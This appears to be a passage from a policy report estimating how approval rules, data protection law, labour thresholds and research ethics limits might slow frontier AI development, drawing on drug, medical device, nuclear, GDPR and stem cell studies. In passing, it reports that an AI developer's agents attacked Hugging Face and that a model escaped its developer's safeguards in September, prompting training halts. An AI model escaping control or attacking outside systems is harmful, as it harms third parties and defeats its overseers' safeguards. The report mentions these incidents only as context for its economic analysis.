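OpenAI also resumed training without internet access, and plans to keep training offline until it trusts its safeguards. The effect of this rule is harder to estimate. A model can learn mathematics or programming offline, but it is harder to learn how to research a question on the live web that way. Engineers can give the model stored copies of web pages, but someone has to collect them and keep them current.

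Further halts are also possible. OpenAI's first repairs did not prevent the September escape. On 22 October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported more weaknesses in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The two training pauses of 2026 lasted a total of 25 days, about 7 per cent of a year. If OpenAI had to stop for that long every year and recovered none of the time, it would gain about 1 index point less each year.

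## What did approval rules do to medicines, medical devices and nuclear power?

In the 1960s, stricter approval rules roughly doubled what American companies spent to develop a new drug. When regulators later relaxed the rules for some medical devices, companies patented improvements at more than twice the previous rate. The effect on nuclear power is harder to isolate, because American reactors became expensive for several reasons. All three industries have had to wait months or years for approval, far longer than the halts of 2026 lasted. But much of their delay came from clinical trials and construction, which AI training doesn't involve, so some findings apply to frontier models much better than others.

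### Proof that a drug works

Before 1962, an American drug company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and the agency had a limited time to object. That year, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments also required proof that the drug worked, removed the deadline and gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on people. Senator Estes Kefauver wanted to stop companies from selling useless drugs at high prices. His bill probably passed only because the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects in Europe, even though the FDA had kept it off the American market under the old law.

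*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) counted drugs with a chemical formula that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced 41.5 of them a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970, a fall of 61 per cent.

To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, he assumed that companies want a stock of drugs that suits the size of the market, and that each year they close part of the gap between that stock and the drugs they already have:

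*n*ₜ = *a* + *bX*ₜ₋₂ + *cP*ₜ₋₂ − *kN*ₜ₋₁

Here *n* is the number of new drugs in year *t*, *X* measures prescriptions sold, *P* measures spending on doctors, and *N* is the number of drugs already introduced. The two-year lag allows for development time. Peltzman fitted the equation to the years 1948 to 1962 and found that *k* was about 0.67, so companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. The equation predicts about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. Companies introduced 25 fewer than that on average, and Peltzman attributed the entire shortfall to the amendments. He also estimated that patients lost far more by missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding bad ones, with a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on prescriptions.

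One objection is that the decline had already begun. Companies introduced 63 new drugs in 1959 but only 27 in the year before the law took effect. Measured from that year, the later fall is 40 per cent, not 61. Peltzman attributes nearly all of the earlier decline to market conditions, and his equation predicts a recovery that did not happen. But he estimated four numbers from 15 years of data, which is a weak basis for predicting the next eight.

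The FDA at first argued that the drop was an illusion, because companies were still introducing as many important drugs as before. Peltzman used reviews by the American Medical Association to test a related idea, that the law had mainly removed ineffective drugs. He counted a drug as doubtful if the reviewers were not sure it worked or if a cheaper drug seemed to do as well. By that measure, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960 to 1962 were doubtful, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964 to 1970. If those shares hold for all new drugs, companies introduced fewer doubtful drugs after 1962, but the number of other new drugs also fell by more than half, from about 33 a year to 15.

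### The same decline in Britain

Drug innovation also declined abroad, which is a more serious problem for Peltzman's estimate. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, object that he blamed regulation for everything his equation could not explain. Scientists might have already made the easy discoveries, or advances in toxicology might have made testing more expensive. Thalidomide had also frightened companies and doctors. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a congressional hearing that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even if the FDA's staff had done no work in those years.

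Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a comparison. British companies could draw on the same science and had the same reasons to fear another thalidomide, but until 1971 they did not have to prove formally that a drug worked. The table shows how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per dollar of research, with 1966–70 set to 100.

| Period | United States | United Kingdom |
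|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

By the late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen to about a sixth of its 1960–61 level in the United States and about a third in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen as much as Britain's without American regulation, that regulation raised the cost of a new drug by a factor of 2.1 (5.94 ÷ 2.83). Using more careful regressions, Grabowski and colleagues estimated a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which they said accounted for over a third of the total increase in cost.

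That range is more credible than Peltzman's figure, but Britain is an imperfect comparison. It introduced its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies that wanted American customers had to satisfy the FDA too. Both would make the estimate too low. But the British data include only two years before 1962, so one unusually good year could have made the later decline look steeper than it was. When Britain began to require proof of efficacy in 1971, its research productivity fell faster than America's, as one would expect if such rules make research less productive.

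Estimates of this kind can also change a lot with a few more years of data. The economist Martin Baily found that both regulation and a shortage of research opportunities held back drug innovation up to 1969. When Grabowski and colleagues extended his data to 1974, the estimated effect of the shortage almost disappeared.

### Why drug development is a poor guide to AI

The FDA's average approval time rose from about 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, according to the rather crude data available to Grabowski and colleagues. Companies also had to run more tests, and a larger share of drugs failed them. In the 1950s, about two in three drugs that entered human trials never reached the market, compared with more than nine in ten later.

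The kind of evidence an authority requires could therefore matter more for AI than how fast the authority makes decisions. A drug trial can take years because researchers have to wait for patients' bodies to respond, while evaluators can run many tests on a model within days or weeks. A developer can also use an unreleased model as a research tool, whereas a drug company can't use an unapproved drug to discover the next one. A rule that covered only release would probably slow AI research much less than the 1962 amendments slowed drug development, unless it required evidence that takes a long time to gather, such as a year of monitored use by a small group of customers.

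Harm from drugs is also easier to measure than the risk that an AI model will help a terrorist or escape its developer's control. Doctors can count deaths and birth defects, so a drug regulator knows roughly what to look for. An authority that doesn't know what would prove a model safe could approve it after a superficial check or keep asking for more tests, and the history of drug regulation gives little indication of which is more likely.

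As with thalidomide, people would probably confuse the effects of an AI law with companies' own reactions to an incident. OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. If Congress had passed a licensing law that month, an economist who looked only at dates would have blamed the law for the pause.

Grabowski and Vernon (1977), in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, add that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies. Frontier AI development has less room to become more concentrated, because the cost of chips already keeps almost everyone out.

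### The first medical device of its kind

American law has sorted medical devices into three classes since 1976. The maker of a low-risk Class I device generally only has to register its factory. A Class II device usually has to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market, while a Class III device generally needs approval based on clinical evidence. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies in which the average cost of meeting FDA requirements was $24 million for Class II and $75 million for Class III.

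*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2016) found that the first medical device in a category spent 34 per cent, or 7.2 months, longer in the approval process than those that followed, which implies about 28 months instead of 21. The study covered 847 approvals in 249 product categories between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

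The first device of its kind probably takes longer to approve because nobody has yet settled what evidence the FDA will accept, rather than because reviewers need more time to understand the technology. Approval times had little to do with how new a device's technology was, and they fell considerably when the FDA published objective guidelines. Without guidelines, the first company works out what evidence is needed with the agency at its own expense, and its competitors benefit from the answer.

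The extra wait costs the first company about $6.7 million, compared with an average of $94 million to bring a high-risk device to market, according to Fierce Biotech's *Study: Device industry suffers from first-mover disadvantage due to FDA regs*. Stern (2013) explained in an online discussion that being first still pays, but that the wait shortens the time a company has the market to itself. The first drug of its kind, by contrast, tends to get approved faster than its followers, which extends its monopoly.

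Small companies were less often the first to enter a new device category. This may be because approval delays hurt companies with little money most, but small companies may also lack the research budget to invent a new kind of device.

### What happened when regulators relaxed the rules

Rogers studied the reverse case, in which the FDA, on its own initiative, moved 12 established device types down from Class III to Class II, including a type of soft contact lens. Rogers compared them with similar devices that stayed in their class and with others that the FDA reclassified only later. The reclassified and comparison devices had followed similar trends before the change, so a later difference probably came from the lighter rules.

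Patents and device submissions rose by 140 to 337 per cent, depending on the comparison group, from a low base of about eight patents and one submission a year for each device type. Other inventors also cited the new patents two to three times as often, so companies were not just filing more trivial ones. The number of newcomers rose by 600 per cent, but from only one company every ten years. The companies with the least experience of FDA procedures increased their submissions by about 850 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for the most experienced.

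Moving medical devices from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect. Patents rose by 62 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant in the comparison Rogers considers most reliable.

Serious injuries did not change consistently after devices moved from Class III to Class II, though Rogers's preferred comparison suggests that hospitalisations rose. After devices moved from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71 per cent. Rogers thinks this is because manufacturers lost the partial defence against lawsuits that FDA clearance had given them, so they had more reason to prevent injuries. Safety improved most at large companies, which can't easily escape damages through bankruptcy. It did not improve after a later round of deregulation, which involved devices that had no such defence to lose.

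In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Fiedler doubts the safety result. Between 1991 and 1996, the FDA's injury database began to include reports from hospitals, distributors and finally manufacturers, and the agency moved many devices to Class I around the same time. A change in who reported injuries could therefore look like a change in safety. Rogers found similar results after dividing injuries by the number of medical procedures, but could do this for only 15 of the deregulated device types. Fiedler also thinks the large effects on innovation probably don't apply to other Class III devices, because the FDA chose to deregulate devices that differed greatly from the rest.

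For frontier AI, the age of the products matters more than either concern. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II worsens its safety record unless the type is at least about 30 years old, by which point engineers understand how it fails. Frontier models are far younger and change every few months, so his safety findings give little reason to think lighter rules would be safe for them.

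The findings on innovation apply only partly to AI. Much of the increase in innovation came from inexperienced companies improving familiar products, and such companies could not train a frontier model under any rules. However, if an approval rule also covered applications built on frontier models, it could discourage thousands of small companies. That would slow adoption more than research.

### Rules that change during construction

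An American utility traditionally needed one licence to build a nuclear reactor and another to run it. Construction took years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could add requirements in the meantime. It did so after a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and again after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, when many reactors were still under construction.

A new requirement can cost much more halfway through a project than at the start. Suppose a new fire rule says that two sets of safety cables in a nuclear plant must run further apart. An engineer can easily change the drawings before construction starts, but in a half-built plant, workers may have to remove installed cables and cut new openings through reinforced concrete walls. Engineers then have to check that the walls would still survive an earthquake, and inspectors have to reinspect the work. Other crews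 wait because they can't close a ceiling until the cables above it are in place.

The utility also pays interest throughout the delay. If it has borrowed and spent 3 billion dollars at 8 per cent, a year's delay costs 240 million dollars in interest, on top of the cost of any rework, such as moving cables. The same delay before construction starts costs very little.

Researchers disagree about how much of the rise in American reactor costs came from regulation. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) uses five decades of data to break down plant costs item by item. Later plants of the same design cost more than the first, whereas most manufactured goods get cheaper as more are made. "Soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers, caused over half of the increase between 1976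 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings, the thick shells around reactors, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that. Labour productivity at recent plants was up to 13 times lower than the industry had expected.

These categories don't cleanly separate the effects of regulation from those of bad management. If inspectors demand more documents, the extra staff are counted as supervision, so some of the soft costs probably result from safety rules as well. But poor productivity also has causes that no regulator controls, such as late deliveries and designs that are hard to build on a muddy site.

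Comparing countries is a partial test of whether licensing drives up costs. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, over half of all ever built. Costs rose much more slowly in many countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell. South Korean reactors need licences too, so a licensing requirement doesn't make rising costs inevitable. The country built similar reactors one after another, which gave its engineers practice and left less to redesign each time.

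Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus measured "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if a plant were built in one night. This is a reasonable way to compare engineering, but it omits one of the main costs of delay. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, who had written earlier studies of rising nuclear costs, replied in 2017 that such choices masked reactors' true cost and that early demonstration plants distorted the trends.

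A frontier training run is much less exposed to changing rules than a reactor because it takes months instead of years, but a rule change could still set it back. If a new law banned certain training data on day 80 of a 100-day run, the developer could not cleanly remove what the model had already learned from that data, and might have to start again and lose 80 days of work. Legislators could prevent most of this loss by exempting runs already under way.

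OpenAI's stricter security rules of August 2026 caused a milder disruption of this kind. Data centres are more like reactors because they need buildings, power lines and permits. A change in building or energy rules could delay the computing power for future models by years, even if the new rules don't mention AI.

### Would the first frontier model wait longest?

Stern's finding probably applies to frontier models more directly than anything else in these three records, because it concerns delays from unsettled procedures rather than the time that biology or construction takes. Evaluators have some idea how to test for abilities that earlier models had, but for a new kind of ability, someone has to invent the test and decide what result is good enough. Under a pre-approval rule, the first developer to build a model with that ability would have to wait while that happened.

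The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 was close to such a case, since it came without published criteria and ended without an explanation. A competitor whose model later reaches the same level can't learn much from Anthropic's experience and may face the same uncertainty. In the device industry, published guidelines shortened the wait.

However, a stronger model would not always count as a pioneer. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* found that novelty itself hardly affected approval times, so a much better model that went through the same tests as its predecessor might take no longer to approve. The penalty would mainly affect the first model to need a new test, such as the first that could carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. The pattern was the opposite in the drug industry, and it might be in AI too, since a government that wanted a new model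 for its own cyber defence might well hurry the first one through.

Where the penalty did apply, it could be far more expensive for an AI developer than for a device maker. The developer in the earlier example, which loses 77 million dollars in sales for each week of delay, would lose 2.4 billion dollars over 7.2 months, nearly half the price of a 5-billion-dollar training run. The first maker of a device loses the equivalent of about 7 per cent of its development cost. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because Stern's estimate may count costs differently, but AI products go out of date much faster than pacemakers.

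A developer that expected such a loss might let a competitor go first. Suppose it is three months ahead of its closest rival. If the authority publishes its tests halfway through the first review, the rival can prepare for them from the start and may launch at almost the same time. The leader would then have gained almost nothing from the money it spent to get ahead. That would weaken the incentive to race, and could slow frontier development by more than the review itself. But developers also want to be ahead for reasons other than sales, such as attracting researchers and using the best model in their own work, and a rule on release would not change those reasons.

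How much the frontier slows also depends on whether developers can train the next model during the review. If they can, the public gets each model 7.2 months late, a one-off delay equivalent to 8.4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If they have to wait, the review adds 7.2 months to every generation, so a developer that normally needs *T* months per generation moves at *T* ÷ (*T* + 7.2) of its former pace.

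| Normal time per generation | Pace that remains with an extra 7.2 months each time |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 94 per cent |
| 2 years | 77 per cent |
| 1 year | 63 per cent |
| 6 months | 45 per cent |

A wait of 7.2 months would cut the progress of an industry that develops a product in six months by more than half, but it would hardly slow one that takes ten years. The 7.2-month figure comes from medical devices, and an AI authority might be much quicker. With a four-week review, a developer that needs six months per generation would keep about 87 per cent of its pace, even if it stopped all work on the next model while it waited.

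## What did data protection law and labour rules do to innovation?

After the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018, developers launched about half as many new smartphone apps as before, and investors made fewer deals with European start-ups. French labour rules for companies with 50 or more employees may have reduced the country's innovation by about 5 per cent. Like most present AI laws, both sets of rules make it more expensive to operate but don't make a company wait for permission to sell something new, so they are a better guide to the effects of those laws than drug approval is. But the clearest losses were among small and young companies, and hardly any of those train frontier models.

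### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies in the EU and companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people there. A company needs a legal ground for using personal data, such as the person's consent or a contract. It must also keep the data secure, record how it uses them, report breaches, and correct or delete data when people ask. Fines can reach 4 per cent of worldwide revenue or 20 million euros, whichever is higher.

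The law often requires only "appropriate" measures, so each company has to work out what would satisfy a regulator. It also applies to companies of any size, as the economist Diego Jiménez Hernández points out in a presentation, so a corner shop with a customer list has duties too. Regulators can step in before a launch, as Ireland's did with Google's Bard, but most companies never deal with them.

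### The apps that disappeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but around 600,000 left in the quarter when GDPR took effect. About a third of all apps left within a few quarters, and launches of new apps fell by 47 per cent.

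These figures compare the store only with its own past. Janßen and colleagues looked for a part of the world the law had not affected and couldn't find one. In the following year, 42 per cent of apps made in the EU disappeared, but so did 38 to 50 per cent of those made in six countries outside it, including Japan and India. Either the law affected developers everywhere, or something else made apps disappear.

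Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google caused the drop in the number of apps in its store. The company had begun its first big purge of outdated and low-quality apps, and more than 116,000 disappeared in a single day, well before the law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and the number in its store hardly changed.

The purge makes the figure for departures hard to trust. Janßen and colleagues anticipate this objection and point out that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave as others. But Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy, so either the law or the purge could explain this pattern.

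The fall in launches is better evidence, because launches also halved in Apple's store, where Google's purge can't have been the cause. Launches began to fall in the second half of 2017, perhaps because developers were anticipating the law or because the market was already slowing. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the GDPR, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already built. The survey suggests a real but smaller effect, though it missed developers who had gone out of business and apps that nobody started.

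How much the loss matters depends on how good the missing apps would have been. The apps that left the market accounted for only about 3 per cent of usage, so few people would have noticed. The apps that were never launched are a bigger concern, because launches of apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, nearly as much as launches overall. Developers apparently can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so the law prevented successes and failures in similar proportions. If they could, higher costs would have discouraged mainly the bad apps.

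Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps. They assume that the law removed apps at random and use the number of user ratings to measure usage, so this estimate is much less certain than the fall in app launches.

### Investment in start-ups

*Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared technology start-ups in the EU with those in the United States and elsewhere, before and after the EU's data protection law. Monthly investment deals in the EU fell by 26 per cent relative to the United States. First investments in a company fell by 18 per cent. Foreign investors withdrew most, perhaps because they knew less about how European regulators would behave.

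*GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (INFORMS, 2021) reports that deals with companies less than three years old fell by 30 per cent. The overall effect was strongest in the first six months and partly lasted through the next six.

A comparison between regions can exaggerate the loss to the world. Suppose investors make 100 deals in Europe and 100 in America, then move ten of the European deals to America. Europe now has 90 deals and America has 110, so Europe is 18 per cent behind, although the total is still 200. Comparing Europe with other countries instead doesn't remove the problem, because the money may have gone there.

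*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter design, comparing industries that rely heavily on data with industries that don't, in both Europe and the United States. In the data-reliant European industries, investment rounds with American but no EU investors fell by 19 per cent. The comparison makes it more likely that the law caused the withdrawal, but it doesn't show how much of the money went to start-ups elsewhere.

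### Less data and less computing

The effect on established companies grew over time. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used the records of a large cloud-computing provider to compare companies that used only European data centres with companies that used only American ones, matched by industry and previous cloud use. In the first year under the GDPR, the European companies stored 13 per cent less data than the comparison implied. In the second year, they stored 26 per cent less and used 15 per cent less computing.

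The GDPR hardly mentions computing, but companies used less of it because they had less data to process. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the law had the same effect as a 22 per cent rise in the price of data. Total production costs rose far less, by 0.6 per cent for software companies and 0.1 per cent for manufacturers, because data are a small part of most companies' costs.

If a frontier developer's costs rose by 0.6 per cent and it bought that much less compute, it would fall behind by about three days, assuming that its compute doubles every year. Its costs would probably rise by more than that, because data matter more to an AI developer than to an ordinary software company, but even a 6 per cent rise would delay it by only about a month. Demirer and colleagues left out multinational companies, which include the leading American developers, so their estimate is at best a rough guide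 for those developers.

### Fewer inventions, or different ones?

The GDPR may have changed what companies invented more than how much they invented. In *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation*, Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2023) followed 6,190 German companies from 2011 to 2020. Because the law applies to every German company, the researchers compared companies whose managers said data protection had affected their innovation with the rest, which they weighted to resemble the affected group.

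The overall share of sales from new products did not change significantly. But the share from products new only to the company rose by 1.8 percentage points, while the share from products new to the whole market fell by 0.9 points. That is a big fall, because products new to the market made up only about 2 per cent of the affected companies' sales after 2018. Blind and colleagues think that companies found ways to improve existing products while reorganising their data to comply, and had fewer people left to work on new ones.

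About 32 per cent of the companies said data protection had hindered their innovation, and 4 per cent said it had helped. The shift towards small improvements was larger among the companies that felt helped, according to *How Stricter Data Protection Regulations Impact Innovation in Firms*, a summary by ZEW, the research institute that runs the survey. So the law prompted some innovation, but of a modest kind. Rammer, Blind and Niebel (2022), an earlier version of the study, reported an overall increase in innovation, but the published version doesn't show one.

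The weak point is that managers sorted their own companies into the two groups, and a manager whose new product failed might well blame the regulation. Making a product that is "new to the market" is also much easier than developing a new frontier capability.

### Did large companies gain?

Large companies mostly coped better with the GDPR than small ones. Demirer and colleagues found that their data costs rose less, as expected if some costs, such as a data protection officer's salary, are the same whatever the company's size. Blind and colleagues cite research on more than 100,000 websites showing that the market for web technology became more concentrated after the law. They also cite studies in which small companies lost revenue and profit but large ones did not.

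Some of these changes may not have lasted. Two studies mentioned by Janßen and colleagues found that websites reduced their use of outside technology companies only temporarily.

ZEW reports that companies with more than 1,000 employees were especially likely to say that the GDPR had impeded innovation. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other findings. A large company has more projects, so the law is more likely to have hindered at least one of them, and the survey didn't measure how much of the company's work suffered.

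### The fiftieth employee

Legislators can exempt small companies, as France does with some labour rules. In the period economists have studied, a French company that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council, share profits with its staff and follow a stricter procedure for mass redundancies. But an exemption gives companies a reason not to grow past the threshold.

Suppose each additional employee brings in 10,000 euros of profit a year and the rules cost 60,000 euros a year. The table shows what a company with 49 employees gains by growing.

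| Employees after growth | Extra profit before the cost of the rules | Extra profit after the cost of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | €10,000 | –€50,000 |
| 52 | €30,000 | –€30,000 |
| 55 | €60,000 | €0 |
| 70 | €210,000 | €150,000 |

The labour rules act like a tax that starts when a company hires its fiftieth employee. Economists find that many companies therefore stay at 49. For such a company, an invention that would let it grow to 52 employees isn't worth developing, but one that would let it grow to 70 still is.

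*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) used French tax records from 1994 to 2007 and found that the share of companies that innovated dropped sharply just below 50 employees, according to Reason's *Study Blames Regulation for Lower Rates of Innovation*. This could be because unambitious companies happen to be that size, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at how companies responded when demand for their products rose for outside reasons. Companies normally respond by innovating more, but those just below the 50-employee threshold responded much less.

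To estimate the total loss, they fitted a model of the whole economy to these patterns. In their 2021 working paper, they estimated that the rules reduced innovation by about 5.4 per cent and harmed consumers as much as losing 2.2 per cent of their consumption would. About four-fifths of the loss came from companies innovating less, and the rest came from having too many small companies and too few new ones. The drop below the threshold is visible in the data, but the national figure depends on the model being right about companies far from the threshold.

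Labour rules in France reduced only incremental innovation, whereas the GDPR reduced more novel innovation in Germany. The two studies measure novelty differently, but the rules also work differently. The French threshold makes small innovations unprofitable but leaves large ones worthwhile. The GDPR takes up staff time and makes firms unsure what regulators will accept, especially for new kinds of product. AI laws could have either effect, depending on whether the main burden is the cost of crossing a threshold or uncertainty about what compliance requires.

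### Would an AI developer stay below the threshold?

Most AI laws also apply only above a threshold of training compute or, for California's heavier duties, annual revenue of 500 million dollars. Suppose that crossing the revenue threshold costs a company 25 million dollars a year, the cost of the 50 compliance staff in the earlier example, and that it keeps half of any extra revenue as profit before that cost. Growing past the threshold then increases its profit only if revenue exceeds 550 million dollars.

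That unprofitable stretch is 10 per cent wide, the same as the one between 50 and 55 employees in the French example. A manufacturer that grows by 3 per cent a year needs more than three years to get through it and might decide to stay below it. An AI company whose revenue doubles every year gets through it in 50 days, so it has almost no reason to limit its growth.

A compute threshold is easier to avoid, but only for developers close to it. A company planning to train a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations could get below California's 10^26 threshold by using about 9 per cent less compute, which would make the model only slightly worse. A company planning to use 10^27 operations would have to cut its compute by 90 per cent to save 25 million dollars. If models do cluster below the threshold, they will therefore be second-tier.

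Developers near the legal threshold could also look for improvements that the law doesn't cover. A threshold based on training compute doesn't include the compute a finished model uses to answer questions, so a developer could train a smaller model and let it reason for longer. That would change how the developer makes progress, perhaps without slowing that progress much.

Developers would have more reason to avoid crossing the threshold if doing so triggered something much more expensive than paperwork. If a new model had to wait 7.2 months for approval, at a cost of 2.4 billion dollars in lost sales, even a leading developer might hold back an upgrade worth less than that. The French pattern suggests that it would save up small improvements and submit them together as one release. Users would wait longer for each new model, but research could continue at nearly the same pace. If the threshold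 were a particular ability, such as conducting serious cyberattacks without human help, the developer might instead try to remove that ability and release the rest.

The GDPR's record suggests that small companies would bear most of the burden if legislators removed the thresholds. That could eventually slow the frontier too, because leading developers get some of their ideas from small companies and, as with apps, nobody can tell beforehand which ones will prove valuable. If a law halved the number of AI start-ups, and the leading developers got a tenth of their useful ideas from them, they would lose about 5 per cent of those ideas. If progress fell in proportion, the frontier would advance by 0.7 points a year less on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The tenth is a guess, and the loss would take years to show up. Thresholds avoid most of this loss by leaving start-ups alone, though they lead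 the few companies just below the line to make some odd decisions.

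## What happened when the law protected embryos, animals and human subjects in research?

American limits on embryonic stem cell research cut the country's output in the field by more than half, relative to other countries, for about three years, but the gap had closed by 2007. Laws on animal experiments have rarely ended a whole field of research, and ethics committees typically delay studies on people by weeks or months. These rules are the closest precedents for AI rights because they restrict research to protect its subjects, whereas drug and reactor rules protect customers and neighbours. Legislators also acted on embryos and animals while people disagreed about their moral status, as they would with AI. But scientists could often answer the same question without an embryo or a chimpanzee, while an AI developer has no similar substitute for its own model.

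### The embryo compromise of 2001

Embryonic stem cells come from an embryo a few days old and can turn into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human ones in 1998. A culture of these cells, called a line, can divide indefinitely, but starting a new line meant destroying an embryo. Opponents of the research regard that as killing a human being. Supporters think a cluster of about a hundred cells doesn't yet have the moral status of a person.

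Since 1995, Congress had barred federal funding for research that created or destroyed embryos, so Thomson used money from a company, Geron. In August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal grants for research on existing embryonic stem cell lines, but not for making or studying new ones. Companies, charities and states could still fund both.

The policy set a condition on funding and did not ban any research, but it also made privately funded work more expensive. Scientists with both federal and private money had to keep the research funded by each physically separate. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said he was limiting his work on human embryonic cells because using private money required a separate laboratory with new staff, equipment and supplies. Mouse cells had also contaminated most of the approved cell lines, which made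 them less useful.

### How far American research fell behind

In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) counted the papers that cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from before the policy, and noted whether each citing paper's main author worked in the United States. A falling American share could mean only that science was spreading around the world, so they did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. American scientists had also discovered RNA interference in 1998, but no law restricted it.

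American stem cell research output was 51 per cent lower in 2001 than expected from the comparison, 59 per cent lower in 2002 and 2003, and an average of 29 per cent lower from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Bush's policy can't explain most of the decline in 2001, because he announced it in August and a project usually takes at least six months to produce a paper. Furman and colleagues point to the uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration froze grant proposals that the previous one had invited. This uncertainty apparently harmed research almost as much as the policy did.

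Rich universities recovered fastest. Output fell by about 33 per cent at the top 25 American universities and 46 per cent at other American institutions, and the top group almost fully recovered after 2003. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. International collaboration also helped. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues declined only in 2001, while papers by Americans alone fell further. State funding came too late to start the recovery, since New Jersey, the first state to award research grants, did so only in December 2005.

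By contrast, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells and compared each country's share of them with its share of papers in two unrestricted fields.

| Where the authors worked | Human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
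|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34 per cent | 29 per cent | 34 per cent |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54 per cent | 43 per cent | 37 per cent |
| Countries with restrictive rules | 11 per cent | 28 per cent | 25 per cent |

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Vakili and colleagues also saw an early American lag, but only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells came out worldwide in the five years after Thomson's discovery. Most of their sample dates from after the recovery, so the early lag hardly changes the total. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* also found no lasting decline, and noted that state funding had at times exceeded federal funding. A three-year lag in a young field matters much more to a country that wants to lead it than to a patient whose treatment is decades away.

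The policy most clearly affected work that destroyed embryos. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy*, found that the American share of papers on deriving new lines fell from 25 per cent in 1998–2001 to 14 per cent in 2002–05, while the American share of papers on how the cells develop into other types rose from 25 to 32 per cent. Only 94 of the 993 papers they studied concerned derivation, so a few papers more or less would noticeably change the derivation share. Still, this pattern would be expected if scientists moved to questions they could study with existing lines.

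The bottom row of the table may matter more for AI than the American figures, because frontier developers don't depend on government grants. A law that protected AI systems would have to forbid something rather than withhold funding. Restrictive countries typically made research on human embryonic stem cells illegal, and their share of it was about 60 per cent lower than their share of other stem cell research. But national bans mainly affected the countries that imposed them. Worldwide output on embryonic stem cells after 2001 did not differ significantly from output on RNA interference, according to Furman and colleagues, although this doesn't rule out a modest global slowdown.

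Louisiana recognised embryos as "juridical persons" and banned any research that used or destroyed them, which is as much protection as AI-rights advocates might want for AI systems. The ban probably did little harm to science, because the states that passed such restrictions generally did not have strong life-science research.

### Did the limits produce a substitute?

In 2006, the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka reported that he had turned ordinary mouse cells into something very like embryonic stem cells, without using an embryo. He did the same with human cells in 2007. Yamanaka (2012) recounts in *The Winding Road to Pluripotency* that he chose this goal when he started his own laboratory in 1999, two years before Bush's decision to limit American funding. These dates don't fit the claim, which people sometimes make, that the funding limits led to the discovery.

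Moral objections to using embryos influenced Shinya Yamanaka. Japan did not allow him to work with human embryonic stem cells, and he wanted cells that could be made without embryos and that the patient's immune system would not reject. He recalled that embryos he saw at a friend's fertility clinic had made him think of his daughters. He also had a competitive reason, because famous laboratories were already learning how to turn embryonic stem cells into heart or nerve cells, and his was too small and new to compete with them.

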